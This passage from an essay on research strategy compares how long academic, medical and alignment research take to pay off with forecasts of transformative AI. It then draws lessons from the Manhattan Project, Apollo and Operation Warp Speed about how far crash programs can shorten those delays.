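where N_j is the stock of papers in the field, R_j is the number of scientists from that field working in the industry, and D and L are delays. They tried different delays and kept the ones that best matched the industry's later growth.

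Adams found that academic research affected the industries that absorbed it about 20 years after it appeared. The lag was about 10 years for academic technology, such as engineering, and about 30 years for science that reached an industry through other industries. Adams and Sveikauskas found a similar pattern in the growth of industries' labor and capital. Research in computer science and engineering took 5 to 10 years to have an effect, and research in subjects such as physics and chemistry took 20 to 30. Industry's own research and development spending took effect in a year or two.

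These lags come from statistical patterns rather than from tracing particular discoveries from the laboratory to the factory. They also run until a whole industry has become more productive, well after the first company uses an idea. An alignment method has to reach only the few companies that build the most capable models, so it could take effect sooner. Most alignment research is also closer to computer science than to physics, but agent foundations is closer to pure mathematics, for which neither paper gives a separate lag.

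### Medicine's 17 years

People usually say that medical research takes 17 years to reach patients. In *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) reviewed 23 papers on such lags and found that three groups of researchers had arrived at this number by measuring different things.

One group took the average lengths of separate stages from other people's studies and added them up. One stage had lasted anywhere from 6 to 13 years, and Morris and colleagues calculate that allowing for this would turn the total into a range of 17 to 23 years. Another group started with advances in the care of newborn babies and traced citations back through four generations of papers. The four generations spanned 13 years for artificial surfactant, which helps premature babies breathe, 21 years for feeding babies through a vein, and 17 years for three other advances. The third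 source was a book on the drug industry, for which Morris and colleagues' table lists an average of 12 years and a maximum of 17.

Morris and colleagues had particular trouble finding measurements of the stage between a basic discovery and a product that doctors can test on people. This stage matters most for long-horizon alignment research.

In a 2008 article quoted in Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*, Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues looked at medical treatments that a study with at least 1,000 citations had claimed to be effective between 1990 and 2004. For each treatment, they found the first publication or patent that described how to make or isolate it. The median lag from that description to the highly cited study was 24 years, and the middle half of the lags ran from 14 to 44 years. When they counted from the first description of any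 similar treatment, the median was 27 years.

Much of the lag came from claims that turned out to be wrong or exaggerated. Treatments whose benefits later research contradicted or reduced had a median lag of 44 years, often because someone had made a new claim for an old substance, such as vitamin E. Treatments that held up had a median lag of about 17 years, ranging from 4 to 50. So 17 years is a reasonable rough figure for successful medical research, even though the usual argument for it is weak.

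All these studies worked backward from successes. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* instead followed 101 discoveries forward from their publication in leading journals between 1979 and 1983, all with claims of clear medical promise. By 2003, five had led to a licensed treatment, and only one of those was in wide use. According to the paper, a discovery that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years was unlikely to lead to one later. Human testing came about eight times as fast when one of the discoverers worked in industry, though companies may have chosen to join the projects that were already closest to use.

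Medical research can still pay off after a long lag. Morris and colleagues cite a study of British research on heart disease, which found that health improvements alone gave a return of 9 percent a year on the money spent, assuming a lag of 17 years. The return would have been 13 percent with a lag of 10 years and 6 percent with a lag of 25. Without a deadline, lengthening the lag from 17 to 25 years reduces the annual return by a third.

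### Project Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s, two agencies of the American government investigated how much new technology owes to undirected science, and reached opposite conclusions.

The Department of Defense's Project Hindsight came first. Teams of specialists compared weapons systems with the older ones they had replaced, and looked for the pieces of research and development, called "events", that explained the improvement. They went back about 20 years, to the end of the Second World War, and identified 710 events. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who reported the results, found that a recognized defense need had motivated nearly 95 percent of them. Undirected science accounted for 0.3 percent, or about two events.

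Sherwin and Isenson thought the value of undirected science might take 50 years or more to appear. Even highly applied research often took 5 to 10 years to be used in a large system, so they were not surprised that engineers had made little use of recent undirected work. They thought such work mostly reached engineers after others had condensed it into general theories, handbooks, textbooks and university courses.

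The results alarmed supporters of basic research. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of it, responded with a study called TRACES (Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science). TRACES examined the events behind five civilian innovations, going back as far as the 1850s: magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a technique in chemistry). About 70 percent of the events were "non-mission" research, which scientists had done without the innovation in mind. This research was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation appeared.

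Hindsight's critics said its 20-year window was unfair because it left out the older science that the weapons depended on. They were right if the question is how much science contributes to technology. But a funder who expects transformative AI in 20 years needs to know how much of the research they pay for now will be in use by then, and Hindsight measured something close to that. With a five-year deadline, hardly any of the research in either study would have been ready.

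The window explains only part of the disagreement. According to TRACES, scientists had finished 75 to 80 percent of the non-mission research by 15 to 20 years before the innovation. The remaining 20 to 25 percent would fall inside a window like Hindsight's and make up 14 to 18 percent of all the events in TRACES, about 50 times Hindsight's figure. The two studies also covered different kinds of technology and classified research differently. Hindsight's teams looked only for what made a new weapon better than the old one, so they ignored any science that both weapons used.

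Each agency also ended up with evidence for the kind of research it already paid for. In *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, Lane (2023) accuses the National Science Foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit Hindsight in advance. TRACES did cover only five innovations, and its researchers chose them knowing they had succeeded. Hindsight also started from finished products, so neither study shows how much research led nowhere.

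Sherwin and Isenson's remark about textbooks may be the part of the dispute most useful to agent foundations. If it applies to alignment, most of the theory that will help before a near deadline already exists.

### Lags in alignment research

Nobody has done a systematic study of payoff lags in alignment, but we can date a few successes.

In June 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip was better. One network learned to predict people's choices, and the robot learned to behave in ways the network rated highly. About four and a half years later, in January 2022, OpenAI made language models trained with human feedback the default for its paying customers. It released ChatGPT that November.

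A later version of this method, in which an AI system gives much of the feedback, went from research to use much faster. Anthropic described it in December 2022, calling it Constitutional AI, and released Claude, which was trained this way, in March 2023. Representation engineering got its name from an October 2023 paper. Less than two years later, Lindsey's team used a technique of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

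Logical induction, by contrast, is ten years old and still has no practical use.

The successful methods spread quickly in part because software needs no clinical trials. Companies also did much of the research themselves, which fits the finding that industry involvement speeds up medical testing. These examples have the same bias as the medical studies, since they include only methods that people ended up using.

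As in medicine, the length of the lag depends on when we start counting. Christiano and colleagues turned people's choices into scores with a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published in 1952. Human feedback took four and a half years to reach customers if we count from the 2017 paper, and 70 years if we count from the statistical model. Hindsight would have counted the four and a half years, and TRACES would have counted the 70. A funder's wait begins when they pay for the research, whatever stage it has reached by then.

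Three years is a fair guess for how long successful near-term alignment research takes to pay off. There is no good figure for long-horizon research. We can use medicine's figure of 17 years instead, but it may be too short.

### Forecasts of arrival

The shortest prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads. He gives even odds that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028, about two years away. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, which he wrote with Lifland and another colleague in April 2026, estimates that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. The forecast depends heavily on trends like this continuing and on success at well-defined software tasks carrying over to real research.

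Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, hosts forecasts of when AI will reach two milestones. In late July 2026, its forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The first milestone requires one system to pass several tests, including a conversation test and an old video game. The second also requires the system to control a robot that can assemble a model car from instructions. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second. They chose to take part, so they may not be typical of experts or of the public.

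The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects a much longer wait. The institute's June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, expected it in 2047.

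The 2050 date leaves out the one-in-five chance that the panel will not agree on AGI this century. Combining the two medians, which is only roughly valid, gives about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. The experts are therefore even less convinced of an early arrival than the date suggests.

Different definitions explain some of the gap between 2028 and 2050. AI could automate AI research years before it outperforms the best lawyers and accountants, or before a panel of experts agrees that it does. But they probably don't explain all of the gap, because Metaculus's harder question also requires broad abilities, including physical ones, and its forecasters expect AI to meet the criteria 18 years before 2050.

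The later date may be too late. The Forecasting Research Institute itself says that recent results on AI benchmarks suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. However, those benchmarks test narrower abilities than a whole occupation requires, so the AGI forecast may not be off by the same margin. None of these forecasts measures exactly when alignment research will stop being useful. On Hobbhahn's plan, human researchers have to finish before AI takes over the research, so Kokotajlo's milestone is the relevant one. Someone who expects people to stay in control for a decade after that can expect much more time for the research.

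### Combining the lag with the forecast

Research can help only if its payoff lag, L, is shorter than the time until transformative AI arrives, T. If a result would be worth B when it arrived in time, the expected value of the research is

B × P(L < T).

Suppose again that AI has the same chance of arriving each year. The chance that it has not yet arrived then halves with every period as long as the median forecast. If the median is m years,

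P(L < T) = (1/2)^(L/m).

We can use this to compare a 3-year project with a 17-year one under two forecasts. For short timelines, we use a median of 3 years until AGI, slightly longer than Kokotajlo's. A median of 24 years represents the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, if we ignore their doubts about whether AGI will arrive this century.

| Forecast | Chance the 3-year project finishes in time | Chance the 17-year project finishes in time | How many times more the 17-year project must be worth |
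|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 3 years | 50% | 2% | 25 |
| Median of 24 years | 92% | 61% | 1.5 |
| Even odds between the two | 71% | 32% | 2.2 |

On short timelines, a funder should choose the 17-year project over the 3-year one only if its result would be worth at least 25 times as much. On the experts' timelines, a result worth one and a half times as much is enough to justify the longer project.

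The last row is the most important. A funder who takes both groups of forecasters seriously would need the 17-year project to be worth only 2.2 times as much, far below the midpoint between 1.5 and 25. On short timelines the project almost never finishes in time, so about 97 percent of its chance of doing so comes from the possibility that timelines are long. Even a funder who was 90 percent sure of the shorter forecast would need it to be worth only about seven times as much, still far less than 25.

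Discounting, economists' usual way of treating delay, gives a similar result when timelines are long. At a rate of 3 percent, a benefit 17 years away keeps about 60 percent of its value and one 3 years away keeps about 92 percent, so the long project again has to be worth one and a half times as much as the short one. The results are similar because a constant yearly chance that AI will arrive reduces the value of later benefits in the same way as a discount rate. A median of 24 years is equivalent to a rate of just under 3 percent, so someone who agrees with the experts can think about slow alignment research much as Nelson thought about basic science.

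A median forecast of 3 years until AI arrives is equivalent to a discount rate of 26 percent a year. Adams pointed out that basic research should shrink relative to development when real interest rates rise, because its benefits take longer to arrive. Few people would pay for research in physics or chemistry if it had to earn 26 percent a year for two or three decades.

The example treats every lag as fixed, but lags varied enormously in the medical studies. If a kind of research pays off after 5 years half the time and after 29 years the other half, its average lag is still 17 years. Yet with a median forecast of 3 years, its chance of paying off in time is about 16 percent, eight times that of a project that always takes 17 years. To match the 3-year project, it would have to be only about three times as valuable. With a median forecast of 24 years, the variation raises the chance only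 from 61 to 65 percent.

For a funder who expects AI soon, then, the useful number is how often research that looks slow produces results early, not the average lag. Among the medical treatments that held up, at least one took only four years. Nobody has a comparable figure for alignment. A funder who rules out everything with a long expected lag will miss the projects that would have finished early. But if each step of a project has to wait for the one before, early success may be impossible.

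The assumption of a constant yearly chance is also too simple. Many people who expect AI soon think the chance is high for the next few years and will then fall if progress slows. The chance also falls over time in the even-odds case, because a funder who gives each forecast a 50 percent probability and then sees six years pass without transformative AI should lower the probability of the shorter forecast to about 23 percent. If the funder stopped all long projects in the meantime, the people who worked on them would have lost six years.

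### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats a result as equally valuable whenever AI arrives, provided the result comes first. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examines this assumption by comparing how much good the same work could do if companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, wrote the note. They described it as rough and said they were not very confident in its conclusions.

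People who focus on short timelines often argue that few others are preparing for them and that the risk of an AI takeover is higher if AI arrives soon. Forethought's researchers think these points are important but incomplete. If AI takes longer, people who work on safety will have more time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem. Preventing a takeover is also worth more if the world would otherwise be in good shape.

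They estimated that, if people avoid a takeover, the future will be worth 30 to 50 percent more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, and 55 to 90 percent more than if it comes in 2045. They think the main danger of early automation is that a very small group will seize power, and the main danger of late automation is that authoritarian governments, particularly China's, will have more control over AI.

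Leaving aside how likely each date is, a researcher should therefore prepare for 2027 if they could reduce the risk of a takeover by at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in that case as in the 2035 case. Forethought thinks experienced people who can start immediately may well meet this condition. Funders probably do not, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before there were enough trained people and new projects. Supporters of crash programs, by contrast, want funders to spend more because there is so little time.

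The two researchers who made these estimates admit that they are guesses. For automation in 2027, one put the chance that the rest of the future would go well at 21 percent and the other at 4.4 percent. They agreed more closely on how the dates compare. If we apply the more pessimistic view of 2045 to the long-timelines half of the even-odds example, the 17-year project has to be worth about 2.6 times as much as the 3-year one, up from 2.2. This change is small compared with the difference between the forecasts themselves.

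Growth in the field may matter more. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of AI safety's money and many of its people, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. If it keeps growing at that rate, it will be about two to seven times as large by 2035. Researchers who join later could then do some of the work that a 17-year project would start today. The formula assumes that nobody else would have found a result in time. This is least likely to be true when timelines are long, which is when slow research has most of its value.

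Forethought's researchers do not conclude that people should leave slow work until later. They note that some preparations for a late arrival have to begin early, and that work aimed at short timelines also builds a research community that can move on to other problems if AI takes longer. A near-term project can therefore be useful after its original purpose has gone. The formula also leaves out this benefit.

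In a 2014 essay, *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord compared an hour of work done now with an hour done closer to the danger. The main reason to wait is what he called nearsightedness. People who work on a problem decades in advance cannot see clearly what form it will take, so more of their effort is wasted.

Ord gave four reasons to do some kinds of work early. It is easier to change a field's direction before it grows large. People can improve their own skills and methods, which makes all their later work better. They can recruit others, who will do more work than they could have done alone. And some research has what he called serial depth, meaning that each step depends on the one before, so adding many people at the end cannot make up for a late start. He recommended spending more of the next decade on setting direction, improving skills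 and growing the field, and leaving more of the direct research on particular risks for the decades after that.

That decade ended in 2024. Ord's reasoning now favors direct research for anyone who expects AI within about three years, because recruits or better methods would have little time to justify the effort. Much of the early work is still worth doing for someone who expects AI in 2050.

Agent foundations is an example of how his considerations can conflict. Its theorems build on one another, so it has serial depth and benefits from an early start. But MIRI made it a priority in 2013, when few people expected the most capable AI systems to be language models trained on human writing.

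## What the Manhattan Project, Apollo and Operation Warp Speed started from

Economists and medical researchers have measured the delays mostly in research done at an ordinary pace. Supporters of a crash program hope that money and urgency can shorten them, and can point to three American successes. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, the Apollo program landed people on the Moon, and Operation Warp Speed helped companies produce COVID-19 vaccines within a year. Their lessons for alignment depend on how much of the science already existed when each program began.

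### The physics behind the bomb

In 1932 James Chadwick discovered the neutron, which can enter an atom's nucleus easily because it has no electric charge and the nucleus does not repel it. But a year later Ernest Rutherford, Chadwick's senior colleague at Cambridge, dismissed hopes of using atomic energy as "moonshine". Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr were also doubtful, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history for the US Department of Energy.

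In 1934 Enrico Fermi bombarded uranium with neutrons and split its nucleus without realizing it. For the next few years, nuclear scientists in several countries tried to work out what he had made. Just before Christmas 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons turned some of their uranium into barium, an element just over half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch concluded that the nucleus had split and released an enormous amount of energy, a process Frisch called fission. A splitting nucleus also releases neutrons that can split other nuclei, so physicists soon began to consider whether a chain reaction was possible.

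By March 1940 American physicists had shown that slow neutrons split uranium-235, an isotope that makes up 1 part in 140 of natural uranium. This was promising for power stations but not necessarily for bombs, because a chain reaction using slow neutrons would blow the metal apart before releasing much energy. A bomb would need fast neutrons, and nobody had enough pure uranium-235 to test whether they would work.

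That same month Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, estimated in a short memorandum for the British government that about 600 grams of pure uranium-235 could sustain a fast chain reaction. The correct figure for a bare sphere is closer to 50 kilograms, but even that is far less than the tons that physicists had imagined a natural-uranium bomb would weigh. A British committee code-named MAUD followed up their work and reported in July 1941 that 10 kilograms would be enough and that a bomb could be ready in about two years.

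Vannevar Bush, who was by then in charge of American war research, had been waiting for a specific plan, and the MAUD report gave him one. An American panel had told him in May that a bomb was impossible before 1945, and in July a second panel could promise no immediate uses. A third panel confirmed the report's main conclusions in November, though it could say only that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235.

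All this had cost very little. The US government's first payment for uranium research, in February 1940, was $6,000, and private foundations paid for most of the American work in 1939 and 1940.

The US Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942, less than four years after the discovery of fission. Physicists could already say roughly what a bomb would require. They also knew of a second possible fuel, plutonium, which Glenn Seaborg's team had identified in February 1941. But nobody had produced a chain reaction, and the only pure plutonium was a microscopic sample that Seaborg's chemists isolated in August 1942.

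### Building before the research was finished

The hardest practical problem was making enough fuel. Uranium-235 is chemically identical to the common isotope, uranium-238, and only slightly lighter. In 1942 the project's scientists were considering four ways to produce fuel:

- Electromagnetic separation uses a magnet to bend a beam of uranium atoms, and the lighter atoms bend more. In 1940 one machine would have needed 27,000 years to collect a gram of uranium-235.
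- Gaseous diffusion pumps a uranium gas through a long series of barriers with microscopic holes. The lighter molecules pass through slightly more easily.
- A centrifuge spins the gas so that the heavier molecules move outward.
- A nuclear reactor, which people then called a pile, turns uranium-238 into plutonium. Chemists can separate this from the uranium because it is a different element.

In May 1942 the scientists in charge could not tell which of the four methods was most promising, so they recommended developing all four toward full production. They dropped the centrifuge in November because its parts kept breaking.

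General Leslie Groves, who took command that September, believed that time mattered more than money and that a wrong decision was better than none. On December 1 he told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building plants to produce plutonium. Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first chain reaction the next day.

Groves also went from the laboratory to full-scale uranium plants without building pilot plants first. This caused serious trouble at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the electromagnetic plant started up in late 1943. Its vacuum tanks leaked, its welds failed, and rust and dirt in the cooling oil shorted out the magnets. In December Groves shut down the first production line and sent its magnet coils back to the manufacturer. The first four lines did not run together until April 1944, four months late. The magnets would have needed so much copper that the Army borrowed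 almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead.

The gaseous diffusion plant was in even more trouble. Workers began its main building in September 1943, before anyone had made a good enough barrier. Groves lowered his expectations for the plant but kept building it.

The project got help from a method that the government's uranium committee had dismissed in 1940. Philip Abelson had kept developing it for the Navy, using tall columns of liquid that were hot on one side and cold on the other. In April 1944 Oppenheimer, who was in charge of designing the bomb, suggested feeding Abelson's slightly enriched uranium into the electromagnetic plant. Abelson was building a plant with 100 columns. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to get one with 2,142 columns running.

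By the end, the uranium plants were working in sequence, each enriching the product of another. Methods that were inadequate alone became adequate together, which was worth more than having several chances at success. The usual calculation for parallel approaches leaves out this benefit because it counts only the chance that at least one will succeed by itself.

Plutonium went more smoothly, in part because the engineers did build a pilot plant for it. Seaborg's chemists studied four ways of extracting plutonium from irradiated uranium, and had to scale up their laboratory process by a factor of about a billion. DuPont chose a method that used bismuth phosphate, though even Seaborg saw little difference between it and the main alternative. The pilot plant showed that bismuth phosphate was unsuitable for one of the later steps, and that the alternative worked well there. DuPont could therefore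 change the design of the full-scale plant at Hanford, Washington, before finishing it.

In December 1942 Bush told President Roosevelt that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945, and he was right to within a few weeks. The previous March he had estimated 1944, and the MAUD report had implied 1943. Cost forecasts were much less accurate. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009), a comparison for the Congressional Research Service, gives the original estimate as about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Gosling points out that secrecy let Groves make decisions without the usual political constraints, as long as the White House supported him.

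### The plutonium gun

The simplest design for a bomb was a gun that fired one piece of fuel into another. Each piece was too small to sustain a chain reaction, but the two together were large enough. At Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that Oppenheimer directed, designers worked on a gun for each fuel. Seth Neddermeyer was studying an alternative called implosion, in which explosives squeeze a single ball of plutonium until it is dense enough for a chain reaction. His superior, William Parsons, gave this work a low priority because the gun looked practical.

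Late in 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann visited and suggested that a much faster implosion would be more even. It would also need less plutonium, and the plutonium could be less pure. This excited Oppenheimer, who assigned George Kistiakowsky, an explosives expert, to improve the technique.

Implosion soon became essential. In a reactor, some plutonium-239 absorbs an extra neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which gives off neutrons spontaneously. Seaborg had warned of this, and measurements confirmed it once the experimental reactor at Oak Ridge had made enough plutonium to test. In a plutonium gun, the stray neutrons would start the reaction too early, and the two pieces of plutonium would melt before they came together. The project gave up on the gun on July 17, 1944. By then about 50,000 people were living at Hanford, most of them there to build plants for producing plutonium,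 and the project had no working bomb design that could use it.

Oppenheimer reorganized Los Alamos that month. According to the Department of Energy's online history of the project, he created one division to experiment with implosion and design the bomb, and another, under Kistiakowsky, to develop the explosives. The explosives had to produce a shock wave that reached every part of a sphere at almost the same moment. The design combined blocks of fast and slow explosive to bend the shock wave into shape, much as a lens bends light. The project tested a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945, one day short of a year after abandoning the gun.

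The implosion work at Los Alamos is the best example in the three programs of new science made to a deadline. It could go so quickly because the basic idea already existed, and a small group had been working on it while it still looked unnecessary. The researchers also knew exactly what they had to achieve, and they could run trial implosions with other metals and soon learn how even each one had been.

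They also had a fallback, the uranium gun bomb. In August 1944 Groves promised the Army one by August 1, 1945, and the United States dropped it on Hiroshima on August 6. If implosion had failed, the United States would still have had an atomic bomb, though the money spent at Hanford would have contributed nothing to the war.

Physicists had predicted from theory that plutonium-240 would form, but nobody could measure how much until engineers had built a reactor. Similarly, alignment researchers could not properly study models that recognize when they are being tested until capable enough models existed.

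### What NASA had in 1961

On May 25, 1961, President John Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a person on the Moon before the end of the decade. By then, American astronauts had spent about 15 minutes in space in total. But the science of getting to the Moon was old. Newton's laws were enough to calculate the route, and Robert Goddard had launched the first liquid-fueled rocket in 1926. Wernher von Braun's team, which had built the V-2 missile for Germany during World War II, was developing a family of large rockets called Saturn for NASA.

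Work on the engine that mattered most, the very large F-1, was also under way. The Air Force had started it in the 1950s. NASA took it over and gave Rocketdyne a contract to develop the engine in January 1959, more than two years before Kennedy's speech. Five F-1s later powered the first stage of the Saturn V, which carried astronauts to the Moon. Stine's accounts for Apollo also begin before the speech, with the 1960 fiscal year.

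NASA still had to learn whether people could work in space for two weeks, how to bring two spacecraft together in orbit, and whether the Moon's surface would support a lander. These questions were important but specific, and NASA could answer them by sending up probes and astronauts. It flew a separate series of missions, Gemini, largely to practice for Apollo.

One of NASA's biggest decisions was how to get to the Moon and back. Flying straight to the surface and home on a single rocket would have meant developing one even larger than the Saturn V. Assembling a spacecraft in Earth orbit would have taken at least two launches. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley center, argued for a third plan, lunar-orbit rendezvous, in which the main spacecraft would stay in orbit around the Moon while a small lander went down and came back. Because the lander didn't have to carry the fuel and heat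 shield for the journey home, one Saturn V could launch the whole mission.

Many people at NASA thought lunar orbit rendezvous was too dangerous, since a failed rendezvous would strand astronauts a quarter of a million miles from Earth. NASA chose it anyway in July 1962, more than three years before anyone had carried out a rendezvous in space.

The Manhattan Project had to build several uranium separation plants because nobody could tell in advance which would work. NASA had a good theory, the laws of motion, from which its engineers could calculate how much each design for reaching the Moon would weigh and how much fuel it would need. NASA could therefore compare three routes on paper and pay to build only one.

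Where NASA had no such theory, it used trial and error. Burning fuel in a large engine can set up pressure waves that destroy the engine in a fraction of a second. This is called combustion instability, and it wrecked an F-1 on the test stand in June 1962. Nobody could calculate how to prevent it, so engineers set off small bombs inside running engines to start the waves, then measured how quickly the waves died down. They tried many arrangements of the plate that sprays fuel into the chamber and of the metal dividers on it. After several years and about 2,000 full-scale tests, they had an engine that recovered reliably, but they still could not fully explain why some designs worked and others did not.

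The engineers made an engine safe without understanding it completely, but they had advantages that alignment researchers may not have. They could produce the dangerous behavior whenever they liked, under worse conditions than a real flight, and nobody was hurt when an engine blew up on a test stand. They also knew that an engine would not behave differently because it was being tested.

NASA also saved time by testing less gradually. Von Braun's team had planned to fly the stages of the Saturn V one at a time. George Mueller, NASA's head of human spaceflight, insisted on flying them all together on the first launch, which succeeded in November 1967. The third Saturn V carried three people around the Moon.

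The pressure to move quickly also did harm. In January 1967 a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule killed three astronauts during a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA redesigned the capsule, and no Apollo crew flew until October 1968. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon in July 1969, eight years and two months after Kennedy's speech.

Apollo cost $19.4 billion over 14 fiscal years, or $98 billion in 2008 dollars. A third of this went on the Saturn V. Stine notes that another NASA source gives $25.4 billion, probably because people disagree about which missions to include. In 1966, the most expensive year, Apollo took $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion budget.

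### What vaccine makers had in 2020

When Operation Warp Speed began on May 15, 2020, its most successful vaccines had already been designed. Chinese scientists had published the genome of the new coronavirus in January. Within days, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on the genetic sequence for a vaccine. The first volunteer received that vaccine on March 16.

They could work so fast because other people had already solved two problems. The vaccine uses messenger RNA (mRNA) to give the body's cells instructions for making the virus's spike protein, which the immune system then learns to recognize. But cells treat ordinary synthetic mRNA as a sign of infection and react against it. In 2005 Katalin Karikó, Drew Weissman and two colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania reported that they could largely prevent this reaction by modifying one of the mRNA's building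 blocks. Karikó had struggled for years to get grants for this work.

The second problem was that the spike changes shape when the virus enters a cell, and the most useful antibodies recognize the earlier shape. In 2017 researchers studying MERS, a rarer and deadlier coronavirus disease, showed that two small changes to that virus's spike would hold it in the earlier shape. Moderna, Pfizer and Pfizer's German partner BioNTech used the same method on the new virus's spike.

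Other candidates also drew on previous work. Janssen used the method from its Ebola vaccine, and Sanofi adapted one of its flu vaccines. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that every company had relied on earlier experience with its type of vaccine. One company had done more than ten animal safety studies on other vaccines of the same type and did not think it needed to repeat them.

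### How Warp Speed saved time

Developing a vaccine usually takes about ten years or longer, according to the trade publication HSToday. Much of that time is spent waiting. Companies normally finish one stage before paying for the next, because the later stages are very expensive and most of the money would be wasted if the vaccine failed. Warp Speed's main policy was to have the government take on financial risks that companies usually avoid.

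GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that officials from the health and defense departments supported six vaccines of three types. Two of the types, including mRNA, had never been used in a licensed vaccine. To be chosen, a vaccine needed good early data, a realistic chance of starting large trials between July and November 2020, and a manufacturing process that could produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. The officials were therefore choosing among vaccines that already looked likely to work.

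Companies then overlapped the stages. All those that had begun large trials by January 2021 did so before their first small trials were complete. One company reviewed its data between two stages in three weeks instead of its usual six months. Another did not look for the smallest effective dose, and accepted that it might give people more vaccine than they needed. Companies also started large-scale manufacturing during the trials, so that doses would be ready if the results were good.

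Some steps could not go much faster. Every company still tested its vaccine on a small group of people before giving it to thousands. The large trials had to continue until enough volunteers had caught COVID-19 to show whether the vaccine worked. Researchers also followed participants for a median of two months after their second dose to look for side effects. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the Pfizer vaccine for emergency use on December 11, 2020, eleven months after the genome appeared, and the Moderna vaccine a week later. Both were about 95 percent effective in their trials.

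Producing enough doses was harder. Warp Speed's goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. By the end of that month Pfizer and Moderna had released 63.7 million, about a third of what they were due to deliver by the end of March. There were too few factories that could put vaccine into vials, and supplies that used to arrive within a week took 4 to 12 weeks. Even with plenty of money, companies could not immediately hire enough skilled staff. The government used the Defense Production Act to put vaccine makers' orders first, sped up visas for foreign engineers and asked the Pentagon to lend 16 people for quality control.

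Warp Speed was only part of the reason the vaccines arrived so quickly. Pfizer took no American government money to develop its vaccine, though the government had contracted to buy doses. Four of the eleven months had passed before the program began. It probably made the most difference to companies that could not otherwise have afforded to build up production before they knew their trial results.

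The six vaccines had mixed results. The FDA authorized Janssen's in February 2021 and Novavax's in July 2022, but never authorized AstraZeneca's or Sanofi's, so backing several types was sensible. However, all six taught the immune system to recognize the same spike protein, and they would probably all have failed if that had been the wrong target. The officials could accept this risk because research on earlier coronaviruses had given them good reason to believe the spike protein was the right target.

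GAO reports that the two departments had committed about $13 billion to Operation Warp Speed by the end of 2020. Most of the program's work on the first vaccines was over within two years. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) reports that the partnership, by then renamed, dissolved and handed its responsibilities to the health department.

### Comparing the three programs

In the table, each program runs from its official launch to its first success. The costs of the Manhattan Project and Apollo also include some spending outside those dates. GAO's figure of $13 billion for Warp Speed equals about $11 billion in 2008 dollars, or about 0.06 percent of American gross domestic product (GDP) in 2020.

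| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Operation Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 1942 | May 1961 | May 2020 |
| First success | July 1945 (bomb test) | July 1969 (Moon landing) | December 2020 (authorization) |
| Time taken | 2 years 11 months | 8 years 2 months | 7 months |
| Cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion | $11 billion by the end of 2020 |
| Peak share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.06% |
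| Age of the key science at the start | Fission: under 4 years | Liquid-fueled rockets: 35 years | Modified mRNA: 15 years; stabilized coronavirus spike: under 3 years |

From the table, we can estimate how much of the time between discovery and use fell within each program. The first bomb test came 79 months after the discovery of fission, and the Manhattan Project ran for 35 of those months, or 44 percent. Apollo took up about 19 percent of the time between Goddard's rocket and the Moon landing, and Warp Speed took up about 4 percent of the time between the 2005 mRNA paper and the first authorization.

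Like the lags in Hindsight and TRACES, these percentages depend on where we start counting. If we start with the discovery of the neutron, the Manhattan Project's share of the wait falls to about 22 percent. But on any reasonable count, most of the wait came before the crash program began.

The programs clearly shortened the rest of the work. The evidence is strongest for Warp Speed because, unlike the other two, it can be compared with a normal timeline. Developing a vaccine usually takes a decade, but Warp Speed took less than a year, and nearly all of the time saved was in testing and manufacturing.

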